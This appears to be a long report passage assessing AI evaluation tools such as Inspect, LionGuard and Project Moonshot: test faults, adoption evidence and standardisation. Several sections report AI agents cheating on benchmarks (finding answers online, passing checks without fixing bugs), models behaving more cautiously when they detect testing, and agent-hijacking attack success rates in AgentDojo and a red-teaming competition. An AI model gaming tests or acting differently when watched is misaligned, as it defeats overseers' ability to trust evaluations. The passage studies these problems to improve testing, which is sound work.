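| Sentinel and Litmus | Public agencies |

Researchers can download the classifier from GovTech's *LionGuard 2* page. Thian, in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, calls it open-sourced, but it isn't fully open source because its use is restricted. Researchers who also have access to OpenAI's embedding model can run the classifier on new Singlish messages and measure how often it wrongly flags ordinary Singlish, which GovTech's F1 scores don't make clear.

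## Do the published tests measure what they are meant to measure?

A test can run smoothly and still give a misleading score. Its code may contain a mistake, the model may find a way around the task, or the model may have seen the answers in training. Even without these faults, a test may measure something other than what its name suggests, or measure the right thing under unrealistic conditions. Much of the evidence comes from British and American government researchers, who found several of these problems in tests they use.

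### Faults in the code

Many of the tests in Inspect Evals began as research code for a paper. A volunteer rewrites the test for Inspect and then has to show that the new version gives the same results as the old one. According to Abbas and colleagues, the volunteer runs a leading model on the new version and compares its score with the published one, and a difference of more than 5% requires an investigation.

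It is fairly common for a volunteer's new code for a published test to give different results from the original paper, because papers often leave out the exact model settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The volunteer then can't tell whether the new code is wrong or the original researchers used settings they didn't publish.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Such comparisons are rare, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

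Checking a rewritten test also costs money. Volunteers run the whole test when they can, but they often use a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10–20% of the items. These samples catch large errors much more reliably than moderate ones. Suppose a model's published score on a 1,000-question test is 70%, and a volunteer runs 100 of the questions. Even if the new code is perfect, the sample score will differ from the published one by more than five percentage points about one time in five. If a bug lowers the model's score on the full test by five points, the sample score will still fall within five points of the published one about half the time.

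Agent tests are harder to check because they have fewer tasks and the agent may fail all of them. Matching a published score of zero proves little, so volunteers have to read the logs to make sure a broken tool didn't cause the failures.

In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then managed the collection, asked users for feedback and received detailed replies from six AISI staff and two CAISI staff. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly configured. Silent failures are worse than crashes because they can lead people to report wrong results.

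Users who didn't trust the code repeated the checks themselves, although a shared collection should prevent such duplicated work. Tests also depend on outside software that changes. An update from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, stopped some tests from working. Other updates can change how a test behaves without anyone noticing, so the same test may give different scores at different times.

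Arcadia described these complaints in an appeal for $50,000, so it had a reason to emphasise how much work remained. But the appeal also quotes AISI staff who found the collection very useful, and the complaints fit what Abbas and colleagues had already written about their own project.

The maintainers now accept code only from pre-approved contributors and ask anyone who finds a fault to upload logs that demonstrate it, according to AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Inspect Evals also has instructions for AI agents to search every test for a particular kind of fault.

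Inspect Evals has stopped accepting new tests into its own code. Authors now keep new tests elsewhere and list them in a register. The project's *Technical Contribution Guide* still points authors to the old quality checklist for reviewing their own work, but the project no longer enforces it. The register system gives the maintainers less code to look after, but anyone who finds a test through it should ask who has checked that test.

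Inspect itself can also cause faults. Its public change log for October 2026 lists a fix for a bug that could end a whole test item when only one agent had reached its limit. Users can check the log to decide which old results to rerun.

Even when testers know that a run broke, they have to decide how to count it. AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes a model's wrong answer from a broken run and from a grader's failure to give a verdict. As with refusals, the choice changes the score. A model with 60 items right, 30 wrong and 10 crashed runs scores 60% if testers count the crashes as failures and 67% if they leave them out.

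A carefully programmed test still gives wrong scores if its answer key is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found answer-key errors in the safety items of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. In one item, the question is why brown rice cannot speak correct English. The answer marked correct relies on an invented slang meaning for "brown rice", while the answer marked wrong is that the question makes no sense. A volunteer who copied this test perfectly would copy the mistake too, and the copy would look reliable because its results matched the published ones.

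### Shortcuts that agents find

An agent can also get the right result without doing the task. In late 2025 CAISI used a language model to search its old test logs for such cases, then had people check every apparent success. Cybench tests agents on hacking, SWE-bench Verified on fixing real past bugs in open-source software, and CVE-Bench on exploiting a specified security flaw.

| Test | Tasks | What the agents did | Cases CAISI confirmed |
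|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Looked up a later version of the software that contained the fix | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the automatic checks without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's private version | 15 | Produced the required effect without using the specified flaw | Several, across at least five models |

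False successes had a small effect on SWE-bench Verified scores. Each model attempted each task once, so o4-mini's five false successes raised its score by one percentage point. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, GPT-5's three false successes would have added 7.5 points if it had attempted each task once. But the number of attempts varied between models, so the actual effect can't be calculated from CAISI's count.

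CAISI concluded that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though its search may have missed some cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. In one Cybench analysis, all 14 models tried to guess at least one answer, and none succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time. AISI says its staff read transcripts before publishing results to make sure cheating hasn't inflated them.

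CAISI responded by changing its tests. NIST says coding tests now run without internet access, while cyber tests allow agents to install software and visit approved sites. Blocking the internet completely would have stopped some legitimate work, such as reading a program's documentation. It could also have made a hacking agent look less dangerous than it would be if an attacker used it with an ordinary internet connection.

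CAISI also rewrote its instructions. It had never told agents not to look up Cybench solutions. Its rule for CVE-Bench was so broad that it seemed to forbid downloading the target's source code, although CAISI considered that fair. A model that follows such a rule may score worse than one that ignores it, even if both are equally good at hacking.

To find future cases of cheating, CAISI has several language models review each transcript. The models work better when they are given the intended solution, and their disagreements help reveal unclear rules. If cheating is rare, a tester can find and discard the affected runs by hand. If it is common, NIST suggests adding an automatic check that marks those runs as failures.

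CAISI staff discovered from other testers' published transcripts that they had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while the others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which was right. Two organisations could have published SWE-bench Verified scores for years without knowing that their tests differed.

### Contamination and secret tests

Any published test is at risk of contamination, which means a model saw the answers in training. Cutting off the model's internet access doesn't prevent this.

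Tests also become less useful as models improve. When nearly every model passes nearly every item, a test is saturated and its results no longer separate good models from better ones. A high score on an old public test could come from contamination, real ability or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The usual remedy is to keep some items secret. GAIA, for example, publishes the answers to its validation questions but not to its test questions. Abbas and colleagues say there is no standard way to run secret tests, and that varying access rules make it hard for Inspect Evals to get results on them.

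NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, announced on 27 July 2026, tests developers' models on secret data. In its road map, NIST (2026) also invites data providers to submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. A laboratory with unpublished images could therefore learn which models analyse them best without giving the images to any developer. NIST plans to publish the results on a leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty in its scores.

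According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the AITE programme launched with three tests and results from only one model. All three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tasks and datasets but gives no timetable. For now, AITE is a promising way to run secret tests but gives almost no evidence about AI safety, because a model that analyses genomic images well may still help someone commit fraud.

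NIST's *FAQs* also warn readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks while the programme is so small. Keeping the data secret makes it more likely that a model solved these tasks without having seen them before, but it can't show that they are representative of a wider range of tasks.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could spot the brown rice question because RM-Bench is public. If a secret NIST test contained a similar error, only NIST and the data provider could easily find it. Secret tests can have loopholes too, as CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench did. CVE-Bench's developers have since fixed several loopholes in the public version, and CAISI plans to adopt their changes.

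One compromise is to publish transcripts from a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest secret. NIST recommends this for agent tests and suggests sharing worked solutions only on request. Reviewers need those solutions to recognise shortcuts, but if anyone can download them, they may end up in the next model's training data.

### What do safety benchmarks measure?

A test with correct code, no shortcuts and no contamination may still not measure "safety" in any general sense. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examined this using eight benchmarks and 192 models. Two of the four researchers work at AISI.

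Item response theory comes from the design of human exams. It estimates a test-taker's ability together with the properties of each question:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. For a safety test, "ability" means the tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards, which is often a refusal.

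The team estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for a smaller number of underlying factors. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Method of grading |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
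| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, whereas the other three benchmarks in its group reward refusals. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to everything would score close to 100% on those three and zero on OR-Bench-Hard. Its average would be about 75%, which might look respectable in a ranking even though the program is useless. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a separate score for each ability and justifying the weights in any combined score.

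The names of the factors need some caution, because Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench were both designed to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but neither belongs to the refusal group. A possible reason is that the three groups in the table match the three broad methods of grading. Some of the apparent differences between kinds of safety might therefore be differences between graders. Regrading all the saved answers by one method would help show how much. The team says that the names only summarise the patterns it found, and that the data don't clearly favour three factors over two.

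#### Ten questions instead of hundreds

The same mathematics shows which questions are worth asking. The information from a question is:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

A question with a discrimination of 2 provides 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 unit of information if the model has a 50% chance of passing. If the chance is 98%, the question provides only about 0.08 units, because the tester already knew the model would probably pass. An adaptive test uses its current estimate of the model's ability to select the most informative question, and updates the estimate after each answer.

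About ten questions chosen this way were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which have between 296 and 1,318 questions each. That is 97–99% fewer questions. The errors were 18–34% smaller than with ten random questions. The advantage shrinks in longer tests, and with 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

Shorter tests would let a developer check a model after every small change instead of only before release. But a shortened test has the same faults as the full one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that reproducing a benchmark's score with fewer questions doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in real use.

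#### Models that behave differently when tested

A model might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. To study this, the team told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every question in some runs and only to certain questions in others.

A statistical check caught at least 80% of cases of selective caution, which produced odd patterns such as passing hard questions while failing easy ones. It caught only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout, because they looked like ordinary strict models. Adding a comparison with each model's past results raised detection to 94–97%. But the first check also flags 10% of honest models, so if few models cheat this way, most flags will be false alarms. A model trained to hide its behaviour might also be harder to catch than one following a simple instruction.

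NIST has responded to the wider problem by asking testers to state what they want to measure before they choose a test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage draft method in which an organisation builds its own set of tests around the concepts it cares about. This could stop a company from treating a refusal score as a general safety score, but the company would still need evidence that its chosen test measures the intended concept.

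### The software and budget around the model

An agent's solver, which guides the model, is often called a scaffold, and changing it can alter the score a lot. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) used Inspect to run five models with three scaffolds on the same 139 questions. The first scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, the second had the model write a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

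Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by as much as 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only six. The results didn't support Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for the strongest models, so scaffolds may continue to affect scores as models improve.

The 28-point gap excludes the many Opus attempts that a software fault interrupted when the model used the two more elaborate scaffolds. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a company could honestly publish a much higher score than a government tester for the same model and questions.

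Scaffolds may matter less for safety benchmarks. Starace cites a study by Gringras, with 62,808 observations of six models, which found that scaffolds had small effects on safety scores when the test format stayed the same. This is reassuring about tests of refusal, but less so about tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking, which depend on what an agent can get done.

The computing budget has a similar effect. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only with at least ten million tokens. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

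A low token budget can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. A minister who saw only the low-budget results would underestimate both the current risk and how fast it was growing.

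AISI now tests models at several budgets and reports how their scores change. A larger budget doesn't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, perhaps because an agent can't check medical advice the way it can check a program by running it.

High-budget scores also need careful interpretation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind some of these results, allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. Such scores apply to a persistent attacker, not an ordinary user.

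### Which faults does open code expose?

Open code helps most with faults that a careful reader can find, such as a broken scorer, a missing setting or a badly written rule. Published transcripts help even more, because some faults appear only when a model runs the test. After users found a loophole in SWE-bench Verified, they could use its public logs to work out how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

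Shared code can spread mistakes. According to an AISI staff member quoted in Arcadia's appeal, CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. If the Inspect Evals version has a bug, the British and American governments may get the same wrong score and take their agreement as confirmation. Two teams that wrote the test separately would be more likely to notice the error.

Publishing the questions and answers makes contamination worse, and short tests could add to the problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released their estimates of which questions are most informative. These estimates are useful to other researchers, but a developer could also use them to identify the few questions most worth training on. If a regulator used a fixed 25-question test to approve models, it would need to keep those questions secret or replace them often.

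Open code does little to show whether a test measures the right thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the answers of many models and found that HarmBench's scores rise and fall with SORRY-Bench's, which reading HarmBench's code would not reveal. Finding out whether either score predicts harm would require data from real use.

The best arrangement is probably to publish the software, settings, graders and some transcripts but keep most of the test items secret. The agency would then need outside experts to check the secret items in confidence, because the public could no longer spot flawed questions like the one about brown rice.

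## Who uses the tools, and does their use change safety practice?

People may not run a published test, or may run it without acting on the result. The table ranks the possible evidence of use from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | A person or a machine fetched the files | Whether anyone used them |
| Code contributions | People cared enough to improve the tool | Whether they use it for safety work |
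| Named adopters | An organisation relies on the tool | What the organisation would have done otherwise |
| Use in published work | The tool produced results that others can read | Whether anyone acted on them |
| Use in decisions | Somebody considered a result when deciding on a release, a safeguard or a purchase | Whether the decision would have been different without it |
| Changed outcomes | AI systems became safer because of the tool | Whether the same would happen elsewhere |

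There is good evidence that researchers use Inspect in published work, but little evidence that its use changes decisions. The evidence for Singapore's tools is weaker, partly because much of their use happens inside government.

### Downloads

pepy.tech's *inspect-ai*, a page that tracks downloads of Python software, put Inspect's total at 115.5 million in 2026, including 3.7 million in the latest 30 days. These figures include automated downloads. Many software teams have a server that reinstalls everything and reruns their checks whenever somebody changes the code. A team of five whose server does this 50 times a day would add about 1,500 downloads a month.

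Automated downloads probably account for much of Inspect's total. The most downloaded version in the latest quarter was an old one, 0.3.207. A person installing Inspect normally gets the newest version, but a server set to use a fixed version would keep downloading the same one. Downloads also averaged about 8 million a month over that quarter, more than twice the latest monthly figure, and Inspect is unlikely to have lost half its users so quickly.

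LionGuard's download counts are tiny by comparison. The table gives monthly Hugging Face downloads, based on a June page from GovTech and an August page for Tan and colleagues' models.

| Model | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 236 | 100 |
| LionGuard 2 Lite | 29 | 49 |
| LionGuard 2.1 | 3 | 32 |

The total fell from 268 to 181, but one research team repeating an experiment could cause a change of that size. GovTech's off-topic filter had 833 downloads in June, more than three times as many as LionGuard 2. Any chatbot might need to refuse irrelevant requests, but few developers outside Singapore need a filter for Singlish.

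Download counts can also miss most of a tool's use. Singaporean agencies reach LionGuard through the Sentinel service, so a single copy on a GovTech server could screen messages for every agency without further downloads. A laboratory can also download Inspect once and install it from its own network for hundreds of staff. Inspect had about 20,000 times as many monthly downloads as LionGuard, but that ratio is almost useless for estimating how many more people use it.

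### Contributions and extensions

According to UK AISI, more than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect by June 2026. The work was very unevenly spread. Among the 15 most active accounts, three proposed 1,000 of the 1,316 changes, according to an undated count by ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. Two of those three accounts appear to belong to Inspect's lead developer, J.J. Allaire.

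People can also improve a tool without writing code for it. In Arcadia Impact's funding appeal, Art O'Cathain, a software engineer at AISI, says that bug reports and requests from users of Inspect Evals have guided the development of Inspect itself.

Some organisations have built their own software on top of Inspect. This is a larger commitment, because that software may break if Inspect changes. UK AISI lists 20 extensions. Fourteen come from AISI itself, Meridian Labs or Arcadia Impact, which all already work on Inspect. The other six come from Anthropic, Hugging Face, the chip company Groq, the research groups Transluce and Fulcrum Research, and one individual.

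### Organisations that switched

Apollo Research retired its own framework and switched to Inspect despite its doubts, which makes the decision look more convincing. It expected to lose some control over the design, wait longer for new features and possibly spend weeks moving its old tests, and it ran into various problems during the three-month trial. It switched partly because Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

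UK AISI's account of this decision is slightly too flattering. UK AISI says Apollo cited features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents and tools for studying a model's internal workings, but Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add these features in future.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, made a similar change. It had built Vivaria, a web application for running agents on test tasks. According to METR's *Vivaria*, the organisation is moving its internal work to Inspect, adding fewer new features to Vivaria and advising new projects to consider Inspect. METR's *Hawk* describes a platform that METR has built on Inspect to run large numbers of tests on cloud servers and scan the transcripts with Inspect Scout. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its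 evaluations.

Apollo and METR are the best-documented adopters of Inspect, and both were testing models seriously before they switched to it. The switch changed how they test and probably saved them work, but it isn't evidence that Inspect led to testing that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

There is some evidence that ready-made tests lead researchers to test more widely. Sid Black, of AISI's white-box team, says that Inspect Evals let the team use a much wider range of tests and draw more general conclusions. But the statement comes from the same appeal for money, and AISI was already funding the project.

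Arcadia Impact also names the US research organisation RAND and CAISI as users of Inspect Evals. AISI says that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing toolkit, but doesn't name them. CAISI's use is easy to confirm from its own publications.

In Singapore, the most visible adopters are the companies behind the 30 applications in IMDA's testing schemes. Changi General Hospital returned with a second application, which suggests that it found the first round worthwhile. But participants did not have to use Moonshot, the government's software, so their participation is better evidence of demand for testing than for Moonshot. Membership of the AI Verify Foundation would be even weaker evidence, since a company can support the foundation without running any tests.

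### Published results

CAISI (2026) used Inspect's built-in agent to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests, some of which weren't public, put it about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI tested every model with the same agent and token budgets, which made its comparison more consistent, but its scores still aren't comparable with other testers'. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower, probably because of differences in instructions, scaffolds and budgets.

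A Chinese laboratory's use of Inspect is better evidence of its wider appeal than the sharing of software between the American and British institutes, which work closely together. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* assessed 18 models for risks including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. The laboratory's main testing platform was OpenCompass, another open-source framework, which it used for subjects such as coding and mathematics. It used Inspect for two tests of agents: GAIA and USACO, a set of 307 programming-competition problems.

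The Shanghai team used Inspect's ready-made agent, limited it to 75 messages and ran each item in a separate container. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest on both tests, with 61.2% on GAIA and 62.9% on USACO. A GAIA question counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Even with shared software, the USACO scoring rule is unclear, because one passage applies the five-attempt rule to both tests and another gives USACO only one attempt.

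GAIA and USACO measure general ability, and the laboratory based its risk ratings on separate experiments. Its use of Inspect is therefore evidence that Chinese researchers found the tool useful for running agents, but not that they adopted British judgements about which risks matter or how much risk is acceptable.

#### A version for robots

Inspect's design has also spread to robotics, which AISI's framework doesn't cover. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate open-source framework that applies the same approach of reusable tasks, tools and logs to physical robots. Jay Chooi, a co-author, has the same name as an Inspect Evals contributor who praised that project in Arcadia's appeal, so someone who had worked on the original may have brought the idea to robotics.

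To demonstrate the framework, the team connected six language models to a two-armed robot and gave each model four unsafe instructions, 20 times each. Four of the models usually refused to stab a baby doll. But no model refused any of the other three instructions more than 5% of the time. These included putting a screwdriver into a toaster and a can of compressed air on a burner.

Each set of tasks took less than two days to set up with the first model and three to eight hours with each further model. Leet and colleagues report nearly 100,000 downloads in the first three months, but like Inspect's figure, this is a poor measure of the number of users.

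### How AgentDojo passed between a university and two governments

AgentDojo, ETH Zurich's agent-hijacking test, is a more detailed example of how reuse can improve a test. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that the US institute's staff repaired the original and added tests for three risks: running an attacker's program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails.

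British and American red teamers then developed new attacks against an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the simulated workplace's tasks and measured success on tasks they had held back. This made the attacks less likely to work only on the tasks used to design them.

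The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new one. A developer who ran only the public test would have thought the model resisted about nine attacks in ten. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other simulated settings, although the red teamers had designed them for the workplace.

The team also looked separately at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but success rates and severity varied widely across the tasks. An attack that rarely succeeds may still deserve attention if it can expose all of a user's files.

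When the team tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%. If attempts were independent, even an attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 25 attempts about 93% of the time. The remaining 20% of cases therefore probably include many in which the model almost always resists the attack. Repeated testing can separate these cases from ones where the model resisted a single attempt by chance.

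Much of the American work then went back into shared tools, though the most effective attacks remain private. According to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the Zurich researchers accepted most of the bug fixes and the new data-theft tasks into the original AgentDojo. The version in Inspect Evals also includes an American extension that gives the agent a command line. UK AISI lists two extra user tasks and one extra malicious task in this extension, which runs by default in place of the basic workplace suite. People who run AgentDojo through Inspect today therefore benefit from the American fixes even if they don't know about them.

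The January 2025 study covered one model that is now long out of date. About a year later, CAISI and AISI helped analyse a much larger public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack against every model.

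That result is an average over more than 19,000 attempts per model, so it is less informative than the differences between models. Some models resisted attacks far better than others, and the more capable models weren't always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A tester with limited time might therefore do best to develop attacks against a resistant model first and then try them on the others.

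The chain changed testing practice. It produced a more reliable public test, and CAISI plans to use the competition data to improve its own measurements. Showing that the chain made agents safer would require evidence that developers changed their models or products in response, and that those changes held up against new attacks.

### Use in decisions

The clearest use of Inspect in a developer's own safety report is in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which reports that the company used it to run Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Grok 4 solved 43% of the tasks without guidance. xAI decided that its basic policy of refusing harmful requests was enough protection against cyber misuse, because current models were much weaker than human professionals at carrying out complete attacks.

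The Inspect result was at most one input to this decision, since xAI also relied on testing by outsiders. The card does not specify a Cybench score that would have led xAI to add stronger safeguards. xAI could also have run Cybench with other software, so even a decision based entirely on the score would be evidence of the benchmark's influence more than the framework's.

A Future of Life Institute (2025) comparison of developers' safety reports also lists Inspect as a test environment. The entry names the same two cyber benchmarks as the Grok 4 card, so it probably describes the same tests and shouldn't count as evidence of a second adopter.

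Eight months after the Grok 4 card, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported results on some of the same benchmarks but did not state whether they were run with Inspect.

| Result | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench tasks solved | 43% | 53% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 2% | 33% |
| Malicious AgentHarm requests not refused | 14% | 30% |

xAI argued that Grok 4.20 didn't substantially increase cyber risk because its Cybench score was no higher than the best existing models'. Under that rule, the acceptable level of hacking ability rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

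The AgentDojo result is more troubling because the success rate of attacks rose from 2% for Grok 4 to 33% for Grok 4.20, and xAI released the model anyway. The rates may not be fully comparable, since Grok 4's depended on added instructions and the later card doesn't say whether Grok 4.20 had the same ones. But xAI published the new rate without the old one and didn't discuss the increase. A company can use a public test in every safety report without letting the result affect a release.

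By August 2026 xAI had changed its cyber tests. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that xAI ran three of them with Grok Build, its own agent software. xAI may still use Inspect, which can run outside agents as well as its built-in ones. It had also used Inspect indirectly for Grok 4.20, through an internal audit tool based on Anthropic's Petri, an extension on AISI's list.

Governments have also used test results in political argument. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found them easier to hijack than leading American ones. NIST published the evaluation with a statement from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "American AI dominates". This would count as use in a decision only if officials had also based a purchase, rule or restriction on the results.

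### What a fair comparison would look like

None of this evidence compares organisations that adopted the tools with similar ones that didn't. Even if Inspect's users had safer products, that wouldn't show that Inspect made them safer, because organisations that already care about safety are more likely to use it. Apollo and METR, for example, were careful before they switched to it.

A better study would recruit companies that are about to launch an AI application and don't yet test systematically. Researchers would help a randomly chosen half set up Inspect or Moonshot before launch, and give the others the same help six months later. An outside team would then test every launched application without knowing which group it came from.

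The outside team would need new test items, because companies might have practised on the public ones. The researchers should also record which faults each company fixed before launch and what went wrong for users afterwards.

Such a study would need far more companies than Singapore's schemes have attracted. Suppose half of the applications launched without help have a serious fault, and the tools reduce that share to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% level, the number of companies needed in each group is:

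n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.2² ≈ 90

With only 30 applications, or 15 in each group, the margin of error would be about 34 percentage points either way. If only half of the companies offered help used it, the expected difference would shrink to ten points, and the study would need about four times as many companies.

There are too few leading AI developers for a study like this. Instead, before testing a model, developers could publish the score at which they would delay its release or add a safeguard, and later report what they did. AISI and CAISI could also publish how many serious faults they reported to developers before launch, how many the developers fixed, and whether the fixes passed a second test.

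These records would show whether testing changes products, but not how much of any change is due to Inspect rather than to the testers' skill. To measure the software's own effect, an evaluator could ask two similar teams to build the same test, one with Inspect and one with its own tools, and compare their hours and mistakes.

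## Do published tools become standards?

A tool becomes a de facto standard when most people use it because others do, without any rule requiring it. A formal standard is a document that members of a recognised body have agreed on. The main body for AI is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Inspect is closer to a de facto standard, at least among specialist evaluators, while Singapore has put more effort into formal standards.

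### What software can settle

If a bank and a hospital use the same software to test their chatbots for leaks of personal data, they will probably run the steps in the same order, store the results in the same file format and report the same details, such as the number of prompts and the margin of error. An outsider could then compare the two tests fairly easily.

Even with the software, regulators, courts and the people who sign the contracts have to decide whether the hospital should worry more about leaks or about bad medical advice. They also have to decide whether one leak in 1,000 conversations is acceptable, and who should compensate a patient whose records leak.

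A tool can still influence such decisions. Project Moonshot gives applications a grade from A to E, and a busy manager may treat a B as a pass without asking who set the boundary between B and C.

### Inspect's formats and AISI's rules

Inspect gives every test the same basic structure and every run the same kind of log. This makes it more useful as it spreads, because new tests attract users, and more users give researchers more reason to write tests for it. UK AISI also lists outside benchmarks that run through an add-on package called inspect_harbor. One is FeatureBench, a coding test with 200 items. Such add-ons help Inspect spread by letting it run benchmarks that were not designed for it.

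AISI requires Inspect for one part of its own work. Black, Arbeid and colleagues, in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, set out the rules for submitting a test to AISI's private collection on autonomous systems:

- The author must build the test in Inspect and follow a set folder structure.
- Scoring must be fully automatic.
- Any custom tool or scorer needs its own software tests.
- The author must supply an Inspect log showing that a leading model or a person can complete at least one item.
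- The files must contain a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that helps AISI detect whether a model's training data included the test.

The requirement to complete one item is easy to meet. If 15 of a test's 50 items were broken, the author could meet it with any of the other 35. Under the standard, authors should also run a leading model and read the logs for tool failures, which is more likely to find the broken items.

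Some of the advice is optional. For example, the standard recommends using a language model as a grader only to check answers against known correct ones, because models' numerical ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias. It also recommends asking an expert how they would do the task. An expert may have a tool that makes the task much easier, and an agent tested without that tool could look less capable than it is.

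These rules spread beyond AISI when Abbas and colleagues adopted them for Inspect Evals, the public collection. Volunteers who had no plans to submit anything to AISI then had to meet its requirements for software tests. This is the clearest case of a government's internal rules becoming a de facto standard, but the rules' influence has probably weakened now that Inspect Evals leaves authors to check their own new tests.

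In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed making Inspect the industry standard for public bodies, non-profits, testing firms and AI developers. They also proposed that AISI help write the requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) certify firms that meet them. The proposal is a personal opinion piece, and they acknowledge that it would take AISI beyond its remit as a security research body.

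They argue that a common tool would lower costs for new testing firms. They also expect it to give British firms "a distinct advantage", because those firms could hire people who already know Inspect and work with its developers. That advantage could hinder adoption elsewhere, since a foreign government has little reason to promote a standard that favours British companies. Inspect's open licence reduces this problem by letting anyone copy the code and develop their own version. However, if several countries did so, their versions could diverge and there would no longer be a common standard.

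### Matching AI Verify to American and international documents

Singapore has tried to show that AI Verify fits documents that companies already use. IMDA and its foundation have published three "crosswalks", tables that match AI Verify's items with those in another document. Two cover voluntary guidance from NIST: its AI Risk Management Framework and a later profile for generative AI. The third covers ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems.

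The table shows every line on explainability in the crosswalks from NIST (2023), AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) and NIST (2025). Explainability is the easiest principle to follow through the three because AI Verify now has only one process check for it.

| Outside document | Item in that document | Matching AI Verify item |
|---|---|---|
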